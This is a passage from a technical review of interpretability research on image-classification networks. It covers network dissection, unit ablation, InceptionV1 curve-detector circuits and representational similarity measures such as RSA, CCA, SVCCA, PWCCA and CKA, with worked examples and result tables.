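6. Give the unit the label of its highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector if the score is above 0.04.

Suppose the mask covers 100 pixels, the concept covers 80, and they overlap in 30. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 30 = 150 pixels, so the score is 30/150 = 0.20, five times the cut-off.

The cut-off is lenient. If the mask and the concept each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of eight pixels is enough, since 8/192 is about 0.042. But a good detector can also score low if it marks only part of each object. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit that scored only 0.09 for "airplane" in a VGG-16 trained on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and ski resorts. A threshold on the unit's highest activation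 still separated ImageNet's two aircraft classes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where chance is 50%.

The 0.5% threshold favours labels for small, specific things. Every pixel in Broden has a colour label, so the score for a colour is computed over the whole collection. A mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels can score at most $0.005/p$ against a colour that covers a larger fraction $p$, so a colour that covers more than an eighth of all pixels can hardly reach 0.04. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) loosened the threshold in an extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, and found that more units received colour and texture labels. Two units that matched paintings and horses at the strict threshold both matched "brown" at a looser one. A label therefore describes a unit's strongest responses and can miss what its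 weaker ones have in common.

### Which detectors appear in which layer

Zhou, Bau and colleagues checked the automatic labels using an AlexNet trained on Places, whose units people had already described by looking at the image patches that activate them most. Raters first decided whether each description was valid. For units with valid descriptions, other raters judged both the human description and the automatic label.

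| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| – colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| – texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| – material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| – part of an object | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| – object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| – scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
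| Human descriptions that raters accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Automatic labels that raters accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Colours and textures make up 96% of the described units in conv1 and 18% in conv5, which supports the familiar sequence from simple to complex features. But the layers overlap a great deal, as people described 22 units in conv2 as object detectors, and conv5 has 23 texture units. Between a quarter and half of the units in each layer have no valid description.

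The automatic labels are least reliable in the lower layers, where Broden has few suitable concepts. These figures come from a scene classifier. Networks trained on ImageNet show a similar progression but match fewer distinct concepts, perhaps because recognising a scene requires detecting several objects at once.

Bau and colleagues counted distinct concepts instead of units in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16. They found 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part in conv5_1, and 51 kinds of object and 22 of part in conv5_3. They used a threshold of 1% and a segmentation network in place of human labels, so these counts are not comparable with those in the table.

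ResNet-152 had the most distinct concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, InceptionV1 and AlexNet. Width explains part of this ranking, since the last layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 units and AlexNet's conv5 has 256. VGG-16 had the most distinct concepts per unit. When the researchers removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and widened conv5 to 768 units, the layer matched many more concepts, although accuracy fell by about half a point. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

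The training task also affects which detectors appear. An AlexNet trained to add colour to greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input.

### The rotation test

Dissection can also be used to count the concepts that random mixtures of units match. *Network Dissection* took the activations $f(x)$ of conv5 in an AlexNet trained on Places, multiplied them by a random rotation $Q$, and scored the 256 resulting directions as if they were units. These matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the real units. With partial rotations, the count fell gradually as the rotation increased.

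The rotation loses no information, because the layers above conv5 can undo it by multiplying by $Q^{\top}$. To check that new upper layers could learn from the rotated activations, Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the fully connected layers of a network with 50.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it. They also repeated the concept count ten times on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and on one trained on Places, and the rotation lowered the count in both.

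They also found a likely reason why Szegedy and colleagues had seen no difference between units and random mixtures. For some concepts, such as heads, the top image patches for a random mixture looked as consistent as those for a unit. The mixture scored lower over the whole dataset, but a viewer who saw only the top patches would miss this.

Single units therefore describe conv5 better than random directions do. This doesn't make them the best basis, because each random direction blends all 256 units, and a carefully chosen mixture of a few could match a concept better than any single unit does. Later researchers took this possibility seriously, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for channels, directions in activation space and sparse autoencoder features.

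How well units line up with concepts also depends on training. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, significantly reduced the number of concepts in AlexNet's conv5, while accuracy rose from about 50.0% to 50.5%. The researchers suspect the rescaling makes it easier for the network to rotate its features away from the units.

### Removing units

A unit that matches "snow" may still have no influence on the classifier's answer. Ablation tests this directly by setting the unit's activation to zero for every image and measuring how much the classifier's performance drops.

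Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to question the focus on selective units. They measured how strongly a unit prefers one class by

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. The measure is 1 for a unit that is active for a single class and 0 for one that is equally active for all.

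Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend most on their selective units by removing units and measuring the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. They concluded that selective units may even be harmful to a network, and that studying them, or finding the image that most activates a single unit, may be misleading.

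They also found that networks that generalise well depend less on individual units. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, then removed more and more units from each. Accuracy on the training images fell faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and correct labels, the five that generalised best lost accuracy more slowly than the five that generalised worst.

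The selectivity measure favours units that respond to few classes. A unit that is equally active for 500 of ImageNet's classes and silent for the other 500 scores only 0.33, although it splits the classes perfectly. Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which does reflect such a split. But they did not test whether units selective for a feature, such as fur or wheels, are important, which they acknowledge is a separate question.

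Their test of importance also averaged over all classes. Removing a unit that matters to only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) therefore measured the drop in accuracy for each class separately. Removing a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on Places lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". For more than half of the units in conv5, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class.

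The largest drop in accuracy among hundreds of classes would be above zero by chance alone, so the effect of removing a unit needs to be compared with that of removing a random direction. In the last convolutional layers of AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a random direction caused smaller maximum drops than removing a unit. The results also explain the earlier finding by Morcos and colleagues. Removing more selective units again reduced overall accuracy less, but it reduced accuracy more for the worst-affected class.

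Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in conv5_3 of their VGG-16 by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on a given class in the training images. They then removed groups of these units and measured the effect on other images. The table shows the results for "ski resort". Its first column of figures gives the balanced accuracy of telling ski resorts from all other scenes, where chance is 50%.

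| Units removed | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The same pattern held for the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

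This is strong evidence that a few units in the last convolutional layer carry most of the information the network uses to recognise a given class, but weaker evidence that those units are named correctly. Bau and colleagues chose the units by the damage their removal caused, and removing a "snow" unit that actually responds to large white areas would cause the same damage. Their network classified scenes, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues found similar effects in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, where removing a unit for signs on a white background hurt classification of "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle" the most.

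### An inventory of InceptionV1's early units

The weights into a unit determine what makes it active, so they can help to tell a snow detector from a detector of white areas. But Olah (2020) argues in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that weights can only be understood by someone who already understands the units they connect. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying units and weights together in InceptionV1, and called a set of features and the weights between them a circuit.

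Researchers began with the early layers, which have few units and are only a few steps from the pixels. They studied optimised images, photographs and weights to sort all 1,056 units of the first five layers into families.

| Layer | Units | Examples of families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Striped edge filters, colour contrasts |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edges regardless of which side is darker |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Lines (about a quarter of the units), tiny curves, corners |
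| mixed3a | 256 | Early curves, small circles, triangles, absence of colour |
| mixed3b | 480 | Full curves, spirals, object boundaries, partings in fur |

The researchers studied some units for months and many others for only a few minutes. They regard some families as probably real and others as convenient groupings, so the inventory is a set of hypotheses of very uneven quality.

InceptionV1 contains features that a fixed list of concepts would miss. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes units that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and a smooth area on the other. They probably help to find the edge of an object in front of a blurred background, and the boundary detectors in mixed3b use them. Broden has no label for this pattern or for whiskers that point left. Unit 372 of mixed3b seems to detect such whiskers, but network dissection labels it "cat".

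### Seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors

The most thoroughly studied family consists of ten units in mixed3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. *Zoom In* lists seven arguments that they detect curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) tested the first four of these arguments in detail.

1. **Optimised images.** The images show curves, even with a diversity term.
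2. **Photographs.** The photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves at its orientation. Those that activate it weakly contain flatter, interrupted or slightly turned curves.
3. **Drawn curves.** Simple drawings raise a unit's activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changes in colour and brightness make little difference.
4. **Rotation.** As a photograph turns, one unit's response fades and the next unit's grows, so that together they cover nearly all orientations.
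5. **Construction.** The weights from the previous layer are arranged in a way that would detect curves.
6. **Use.** Units in the next layer use them to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.
7. **Reimplementation.** A network with weights set by hand according to this account responds much like the original.

The first argument shows that curves are enough to activate the units, and the second shows what activates them in practice. Clocks are common among the photographs that activate the units most, but the units also respond to drawn curves, so they are not clock detectors. The last three arguments depend on the names given to units in neighbouring layers, and the evidence for most of those names is weaker than the evidence for the curve detectors.

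Cammarata and colleagues also measured how much of the activity of one unit, 379, comes from curves. The unit is active at about 11% of the positions in the dataset, mostly weakly. One researcher labelled more than 800 image patches without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves, but strong activations are so rare that most patches labelled as curves activated the unit weakly or not at all.

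The researchers weighted each activation by its size, so that stronger activations counted for more, as they do in the unit's average output. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's activity. The researchers attribute most of the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller missed. They support this with pictures showing which mixed3a units contributed to each activation, and many of these pictures reveal subtle curves. However, the pictures are weighted by the same connections that favour early curve detectors, so they would tend to look curved anyway. The 55% is also based on one person's labels for one unit.

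The experiments also revealed imperfections. Barely visible changes in a drawing's angle or curvature can change a unit's activation by several standard deviations. The units also respond partially to straight edges and angles at the right orientation, and to short lines perpendicular to the curve. There is no settled explanation for the response to perpendicular lines.

### Reading a circuit from its weights

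The connection between an early curve detector in mixed3a and a full one in mixed3b consists of a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. InceptionV1 computes it in two steps, with 1 × 1 filters that reduce the number of channels and then 5 × 5 filters. To get a single grid from channel $m$ to unit $c$, *Zoom In* multiplies the two sets of weights and sums over the channels $b$ in between:

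$$W_c(u,v,m)=\sum_b w^{5\times5}_c(u,v,b)\;w^{1\times1}_b(m)$$

This ignores the step that sets negative values to zero between the two sets of filters, so the grid is an approximation.

If both units prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later unit is active when the early detector finds short pieces of curve at several points along a longer one. If the two units prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. This may explain why the detectors in mixed3b do not respond to curves turned 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, while the early detectors in mixed3a respond to them weakly. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation the units prefer.

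The same interpretation extends to earlier layers. The early curves in mixed3a get their input from lines and tiny curves in conv2d2, which combine edges from conv2d1. Together, these steps describe how a network can get from pixels to curves. According to the site Dynamically Typed's summary of an article by Voss and colleagues (2021), all 30 curve-related units in mixed3b are in the branch with 5 × 5 filters.

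In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account by building a curve detector with all its weights set by hand. Its responses to drawn curves of different radii and orientations were approximately the same as InceptionV1's. This match is better evidence than a plausible reading of the weights, because the account could have failed the test. It shows that the algorithm can produce such responses, but the original units also have many smaller weights whose role remains unexplained.

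*Zoom In* also describes circuits in later layers, with less testing. A unit in mixed4c detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no comparable unit and instead spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Weights are much harder to interpret when units are polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated meanings, and researchers later disputed how common such units are. The curve family also turned out to be incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve detectors that appear only as directions across several units.

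### The universality conjecture

The detailed measurements are from InceptionV1. *Zoom In* also conjectures that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", which it calls universality. If this is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it for many networks; otherwise, they would have to start again with each one.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found similar curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a 50-layer ResNet. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in networks trained on Places. They call this evidence anecdotal because they had not compared networks systematically. A high correlation between units in two networks would not show that the units detect the same feature, because a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector would be active on many of the same photographs.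 A proper test would first establish what the units detect in each network and then check whether the same pattern of weights connects them. Later studies compared networks more systematically.

The dissection results suggest that universality is less likely for later layers, at least across tasks. Zhou, Bau and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and trained it further on Places. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their labels. Among the others, one dog detector became a horse detector, another became a cow detector, and a white-dog detector began to respond to waterfalls. When they instead trained a Places network further on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors.

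## Measures of similarity between layers, 2008 to 2019

Similarity measures score how alike two layers are without requiring anyone to know what their units detect. Neuroscientists needed such a measure early on because there is no obvious way to match the units of a computer model to brain cells.

### Representational similarity analysis

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models, and also with recordings from other people, species and instruments. Their method, RSA, compares how two systems arrange the same images:

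1. Show $n$ images to both systems. For each image $i$, write the responses of one system as a row of numbers $x_i$.
2. For every pair of images, compute how much the two rows differ. A common choice is 1 minus their correlation:

$$D_{ij}=1-\operatorname{corr}(x_i,x_j)$$

3. Collect these numbers in an $n\times n$ table, the representational dissimilarity matrix. Do the same for the other system.
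4. Correlate the entries of the two tables.

A dissimilarity of 0 means the two images produce perfectly correlated responses, 1 means the responses are uncorrelated, and 2 means they are exactly opposite. The table is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so 96 images give 96 × 95 / 2 = 4,560 different entries. The size of the table doesn't depend on the number of units, so a layer with 4,096 units can be compared with a few hundred measurements from a brain.

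Renumbering the units or multiplying all activations by the same number doesn't change the table. Rotating the activation space doesn't change it either if step 2 uses Euclidean distances. If step 2 uses correlations, a rotation can change the table, because the formula first subtracts each image's average over all units, and this average depends on the choice of axes.

### AlexNet and the visual cortex

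*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used RSA to compare the eight layers of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and many older models of vision, mainly with the inferior temporal cortex (IT). IT is a late stage of visual processing that serves object recognition in people and monkeys. The data were human brain scans for 96 images of isolated objects and monkey cell recordings for 92 of them.

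They correlated the tables with Kendall's $\tau_A$, which uses only the order of the entries. It is the share of all pairs of entries on which the two tables agree about which entry is larger, minus the share on which they disagree. Without ties, a value of 0.24 means that the tables agree on 62% of pairs and disagree on 38%.

| AlexNet layer | Human IT | Monkey IT | Human early visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
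| conv1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| conv2 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| conv3 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| conv4 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| conv5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| fc6 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| fc7 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| fc8 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The match with IT grows almost steadily up to fc7 and drops at fc8, the layer that outputs class scores. Early visual cortex matches conv2 and conv3 best. Noise in the brain scans limits all these values, and Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte estimated that even a perfect model would score only between 0.26 and 0.48 for human IT. A combination of 27 older models reached 0.17.

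Conv1 scored 0.01 against early visual cortex, which is odd because its filters are mostly edge detectors, like many cells there, and a standard model of such cells scored 0.12. A layer can evidently contain the expected filters and still arrange whole images differently from the cortex.

No layer quite reached the range for a perfect model. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte then used 884 other images to train three linear classifiers on fc7, which separated animate from inanimate things, faces from non-faces and bodies from non-bodies. They combined the classifiers' outputs with the eight layers and fitted a weight for each, testing each time on images left out of the fitting. The combination scored 0.38 for human IT, well inside the range. AlexNet therefore already had the necessary information but gave it too little weight. A linear classifier on fc7 could tell animate from inanimate things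 with 96% accuracy, although fc7 separates them less strongly than IT does.

The 96 images are a small sample, and half of them show animate things, so the division between animate and inanimate has a large influence on every score. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, used 1,960 images of 49 objects, with varying positions, sizes, angles and backgrounds, and recordings from 168 sites in the IT of two macaques. They tested only the layer before the class scores, in AlexNet and in Zeiler and Fergus's network. Both networks resembled IT more closely than recordings from V4, an earlier visual area, did, but not as closely as two halves of the IT sites resembled each other. When they fitted a linear transformation from the networks' activations to the recordings before comparing them, this gap disappeared.

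*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes a related 2014 study of macaques that predicted responses at single recording sites instead of comparing tables. The study found that the last layer of a convolutional network best predicted IT and the layer before it best predicted V4. This method also fits weights to the network's units before measuring the match, so the measured similarity between a layer and a brain area depends partly on whether the comparison allows a linear transformation.

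### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows any such transformation, on both sides. Let $X$ and $Y$ be representations of the same $n$ images, with $p_1$ and $p_2$ columns, where $p_1\le p_2$. Subtract the mean from every column. CCA looks for a weighted sum of the units in each layer, $Xw$ and $Ys$, such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the images:

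$$\rho_1=\max_{w,s}\;\frac{w^{\top}\Sigma_{XY}\,s}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}\,w}\;\sqrt{s^{\top}\Sigma_{YY}\,s}}$$

Here $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are the covariance matrices of the two layers, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ holds the covariances between units of one layer and units of the other. Substituting $w=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}u$ and $s=\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}v$ simplifies the fraction to

$$\frac{u^{\top}M\,v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},\qquad M=\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$$

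The largest value of this fraction is the largest singular value of $M$, which a standard matrix factorisation provides. The next singular value, $\rho_2$, is the highest correlation between sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. This gives $p_1$ canonical correlations between 0 and 1.

To get one number, researchers usually take the mean of the list or, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also records, the mean of the squares:

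$$\bar\rho=\frac1{p_1}\sum_{i}\rho_i\qquad\qquad R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac1{p_1}\sum_i\rho_i^2$$

The factors $\Sigma_{XX}^{-1/2}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}^{-1/2}$ rescale each layer so that all directions have the same variance. The CCA result therefore doesn't depend on how strongly a layer varies along any direction. More generally, replacing $X$ with $XA$ for any invertible matrix $A$ doesn't change the result, because $Xw=(XA)(A^{-1}w)$, so both matrices give the same weighted sums.

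Invariance to invertible linear transformations can be an advantage, because a fully connected layer that follows can compensate for them. If its weights are $W$ for input $X$, then weights $A^{-1}W$ produce exactly the same output from $XA$. Perfect canonical correlations between two layers of equal width on a set of images also mean that linear probes can extract the same information from both layers on those images.

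### SVCCA and PWCCA

The plain mean gives every pair of directions the same importance, including directions along which a layer hardly varies. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, regarded most of these as noise and removed them first:

1. Factorise each centred representation by singular value decomposition, $X=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$
2. Keep the first $k$ directions, enough to explain 99% of the variance:

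$$\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i^2\;\ge\;0.99\sum_i\sigma_i^2$$

3. Run CCA on the directions that remain in each layer and average the correlations.

For two versions of the same convolutional layer, Raghu and colleagues treat every position as a separate row. For different layers, they give each channel at each position its own column, which produces very large matrices. They show that a Fourier transform of each channel splits the problem into blocks no larger than the number of channels, under idealised assumptions about the images and the edges of the layers.

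They also tested whether the network's accuracy depends on these directions. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, they restricted a fully connected layer of 512 units to the 25 directions that matched best between two training runs, and accuracy stayed nearly the same. Keeping random units or the most active ones instead required far more of them to reach the same accuracy. Even 100 well-chosen units could not maintain the accuracy of the first 20 directions, so each direction must involve at least five units on average.

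This does not necessarily contradict *Network Dissection*, in which single units of AlexNet's conv5 matched far more human concepts than rotated directions did. That experiment measured matches with concepts people have names for, while this one measured what the classifier needs, and the two used different networks and layers.

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with its final state and found that the layers nearest the input generally settled first. Zeiler and Fergus had seen the same pattern in their visualisations of units in a network similar to AlexNet. A version of CCA applied to an ImageNet ResNet showed that the network became sensitive to fire trucks in earlier layers than to particular dog breeds.

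Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, kept all the directions but weighted them. They had noticed that many canonical correlations between a layer during training and its final state were still changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off. Directions that stabilised early stayed stable, so the ones that kept drifting were probably unimportant to the task.

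Their measure, projection-weighted CCA or PWCCA, gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. Let $h_i=Xw_i$ be the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA finds in $X$, scaled to length 1, and let $x_j$ be the column of activations of unit $j$. Then

$$\text{PWCCA}=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\,\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\big|\langle h_i,x_j\rangle\big|$$

In an artificial test, two representations had some shared dimensions and some unrelated ones. As the proportion of unrelated dimensions grew, the plain mean fell sharply, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA barely fell. PWCCA's weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two layers can change the score.

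Morcos and colleagues compared groups of five CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In the later layers, networks trained on correct labels were more similar to each other than networks trained on shuffled labels were, but there was no such difference in the early layers. Wider networks were more similar to each other than narrow ones, and networks that were more similar to each other were also more accurate on new images.

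### When units outnumber images

Neither refinement removes a basic problem with CCA. If a layer has as many linearly independent columns of activations as there are images, some weighted sum of its units equals any given list of values over those images. When both layers meet this condition, CCA can pick the same list in each and find perfect correlations, even if one network is untrained.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that this affects every measure $s$ that ignores invertible linear transformations, not only CCA. Let $X$ and $Y$ be any two $n\times p$ matrices of rank $n$, with $p\ge n$:

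1. Add $p-n$ rows to $X$ to get an invertible square matrix $X'$, and extend $Y$ to $Y'$ in the same way.
2. Let $A=X'^{-1}Y'$, which is also invertible. Then $X'A=Y'$, and the first $n$ rows of this equation are $XA=Y$.
3. For any third representation $Z$, it follows that $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$.

The measure therefore gives $X$ and $Y$ the same score against any other representation, whatever the two layers encode. The full grid of InceptionV1's mixed4c can easily fall into this range, because it has about twice as many columns as ImageNet has validation images.

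The problem grows gradually as the number of units approaches the number of images. For two unrelated layers with random activations, $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$ averages about $p_2/n$. With 512 units per layer, that is about 0.5 for 1,000 images, and it takes about 50,000 images to bring it down to 0.01. SVCCA reduces the number of images needed by comparing fewer directions, but layers with many substantial directions still need many images.

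Kornblith and colleagues also questioned whether a measure should ignore variance. Gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which its input varies most, so multiplying a layer by $A$ would change how the layers above it train. Networks trained from different random starts also shared the directions with the largest variance. CCA gives the same score whether two networks match only in these directions or only in an equal number of low-variance ones.

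### Centred kernel alignment

Their alternative returns to the idea behind RSA and compares tables of images. For a centred representation $X$, the matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the dot product between every pair of images. To compare two such tables, multiply the matching entries and add up the products. This sum equals another one, over pairs of units:

$$\sum_{i,j}(XX^{\top})_{ij}\,(YY^{\top})_{ij}=\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})=\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$$

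where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The right-hand side adds up the squared dot products between each unit in one layer and each unit in the other. Dividing by the sizes of the two tables gives linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is read as one long vector, and it lies between 0 and 1. Other versions replace the dot product with a different measure of similarity between images. Kornblith and colleagues also tried one that decreases with distance (an RBF kernel) and got mostly similar results. Statisticians had used the linear formula since 1976, under the name RV coefficient. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to a form of RSA under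 certain conditions.

Writing both measures in terms of principal components shows how CKA differs from CCA. Let $u_X^i$ be the $i$-th principal component of $X$, as a list of values over the images with length 1, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be proportional to the variance it explains. Then

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2\qquad\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\,\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

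CCA counts every pair of components equally, while CKA weights each pair by the variance of both. Low-variance components barely affect the CKA score, so CKA needs no cut-off like SVCCA's.

| Measure | Unaffected by rotation | Unaffected by scaling all units equally | Unaffected by other invertible linear changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA with Euclidean distances | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
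| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same directions |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No |
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No |

PWCCA is sensitive to rotation because each of its weights is a sum of absolute values over individual units. If the weights used squares instead and the correlations were also squared, PWCCA would equal the share of the variance in $X$ that a linear regression on $Y$ explains.

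*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists CKA among the most widely used measures for comparing networks. CKA can also be used in training. In *MIPIC*, Phung, Vu and colleagues (2026) train language models with 1 − CKA as a penalty, so that shortened representations of a text keep the arrangement of the full ones.

### Four images and two units

A layer with two units illustrates these differences. Suppose four images produce the activations (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Unit 1's column, which holds its activations across the four images, is (1, 1, −1, −1), and unit 2's is (1, −1, 1, −1). Both columns already have a mean of zero.

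Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives unit 1 the new column

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(1+1,\;1-1,\;-1+1,\;-1-1)\approx(1.41,\;0,\;0,\;-1.41)$$

Unit 1 now peaks on image 1 alone. The distances between the images haven't changed, and CKA between the old and new layers is exactly 1.

Tripling unit 1 instead gives the activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). With $X$ for the original layer and $Y$ for the new one,

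$$Y^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}12&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad X^{\top}X=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\quad Y^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}36&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{12^2+4^2}{\sqrt{4^2+4^2}\,\sqrt{36^2+4^2}}=\frac{160}{5.66\times36.22}\approx0.78$$

Both canonical correlations are still 1, because dividing unit 1 by three restores the original layer.

| Change to the layer | Images that activate unit 1 most | CKA | CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA | RSA with squared distances |
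|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 1 tripled | 1 and 2 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.59 |

A similarity score can therefore miss a change that is visible in pictures of a unit. After the rotation, someone who looked at unit 1's top images would describe a different feature, yet every score in the table is perfect. Tripling would not change the top images or an image optimised to activate unit 1, but CKA and RSA fall because images 1 and 3 are now three times as far apart.

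The example also works without negative numbers. Adding 2 to every activation makes both the original and the rotated layer positive, as the output of a real layer would be, and changes no score, because subtracting the column means removes the 2.

The same layer also exposes a weakness in SVCCA's cut-off. If unit 1 is multiplied by ten in one copy of the layer and unit 2 by ten in another, the enlarged unit in each copy explains 100/101, or just over 99%, of the variance, so SVCCA discards the other unit. It then compares the two remaining units, which are uncorrelated, and returns 0. Plain CCA returns 1, and CKA returns about 0.02.

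CCA would stop being informative in this example if each layer had three independent units instead of two. Each column has a mean of zero, so with four images at most three columns can be linearly independent. Any two layers with three independent units would therefore have perfect canonical correlations.

### Matching layers between networks

Since the measures can disagree this much, Kornblith and colleagues looked for a case where the right answer seemed clear. They trained ten networks with the same ten-layer architecture to classify CIFAR-10 images, each from a different random start. For each layer of one network, they then found the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Leaving out the output layer, there were nine candidates, so guessing would succeed about 11% of the time.

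| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without the division by size | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| CKA with an RBF kernel, three widths | 80.6%, 99.1%, 99.3% |

Most versions of CCA did no better than guessing. Other cut-offs for SVCCA, from 50% of the variance upwards, did not reveal the order of the layers either.

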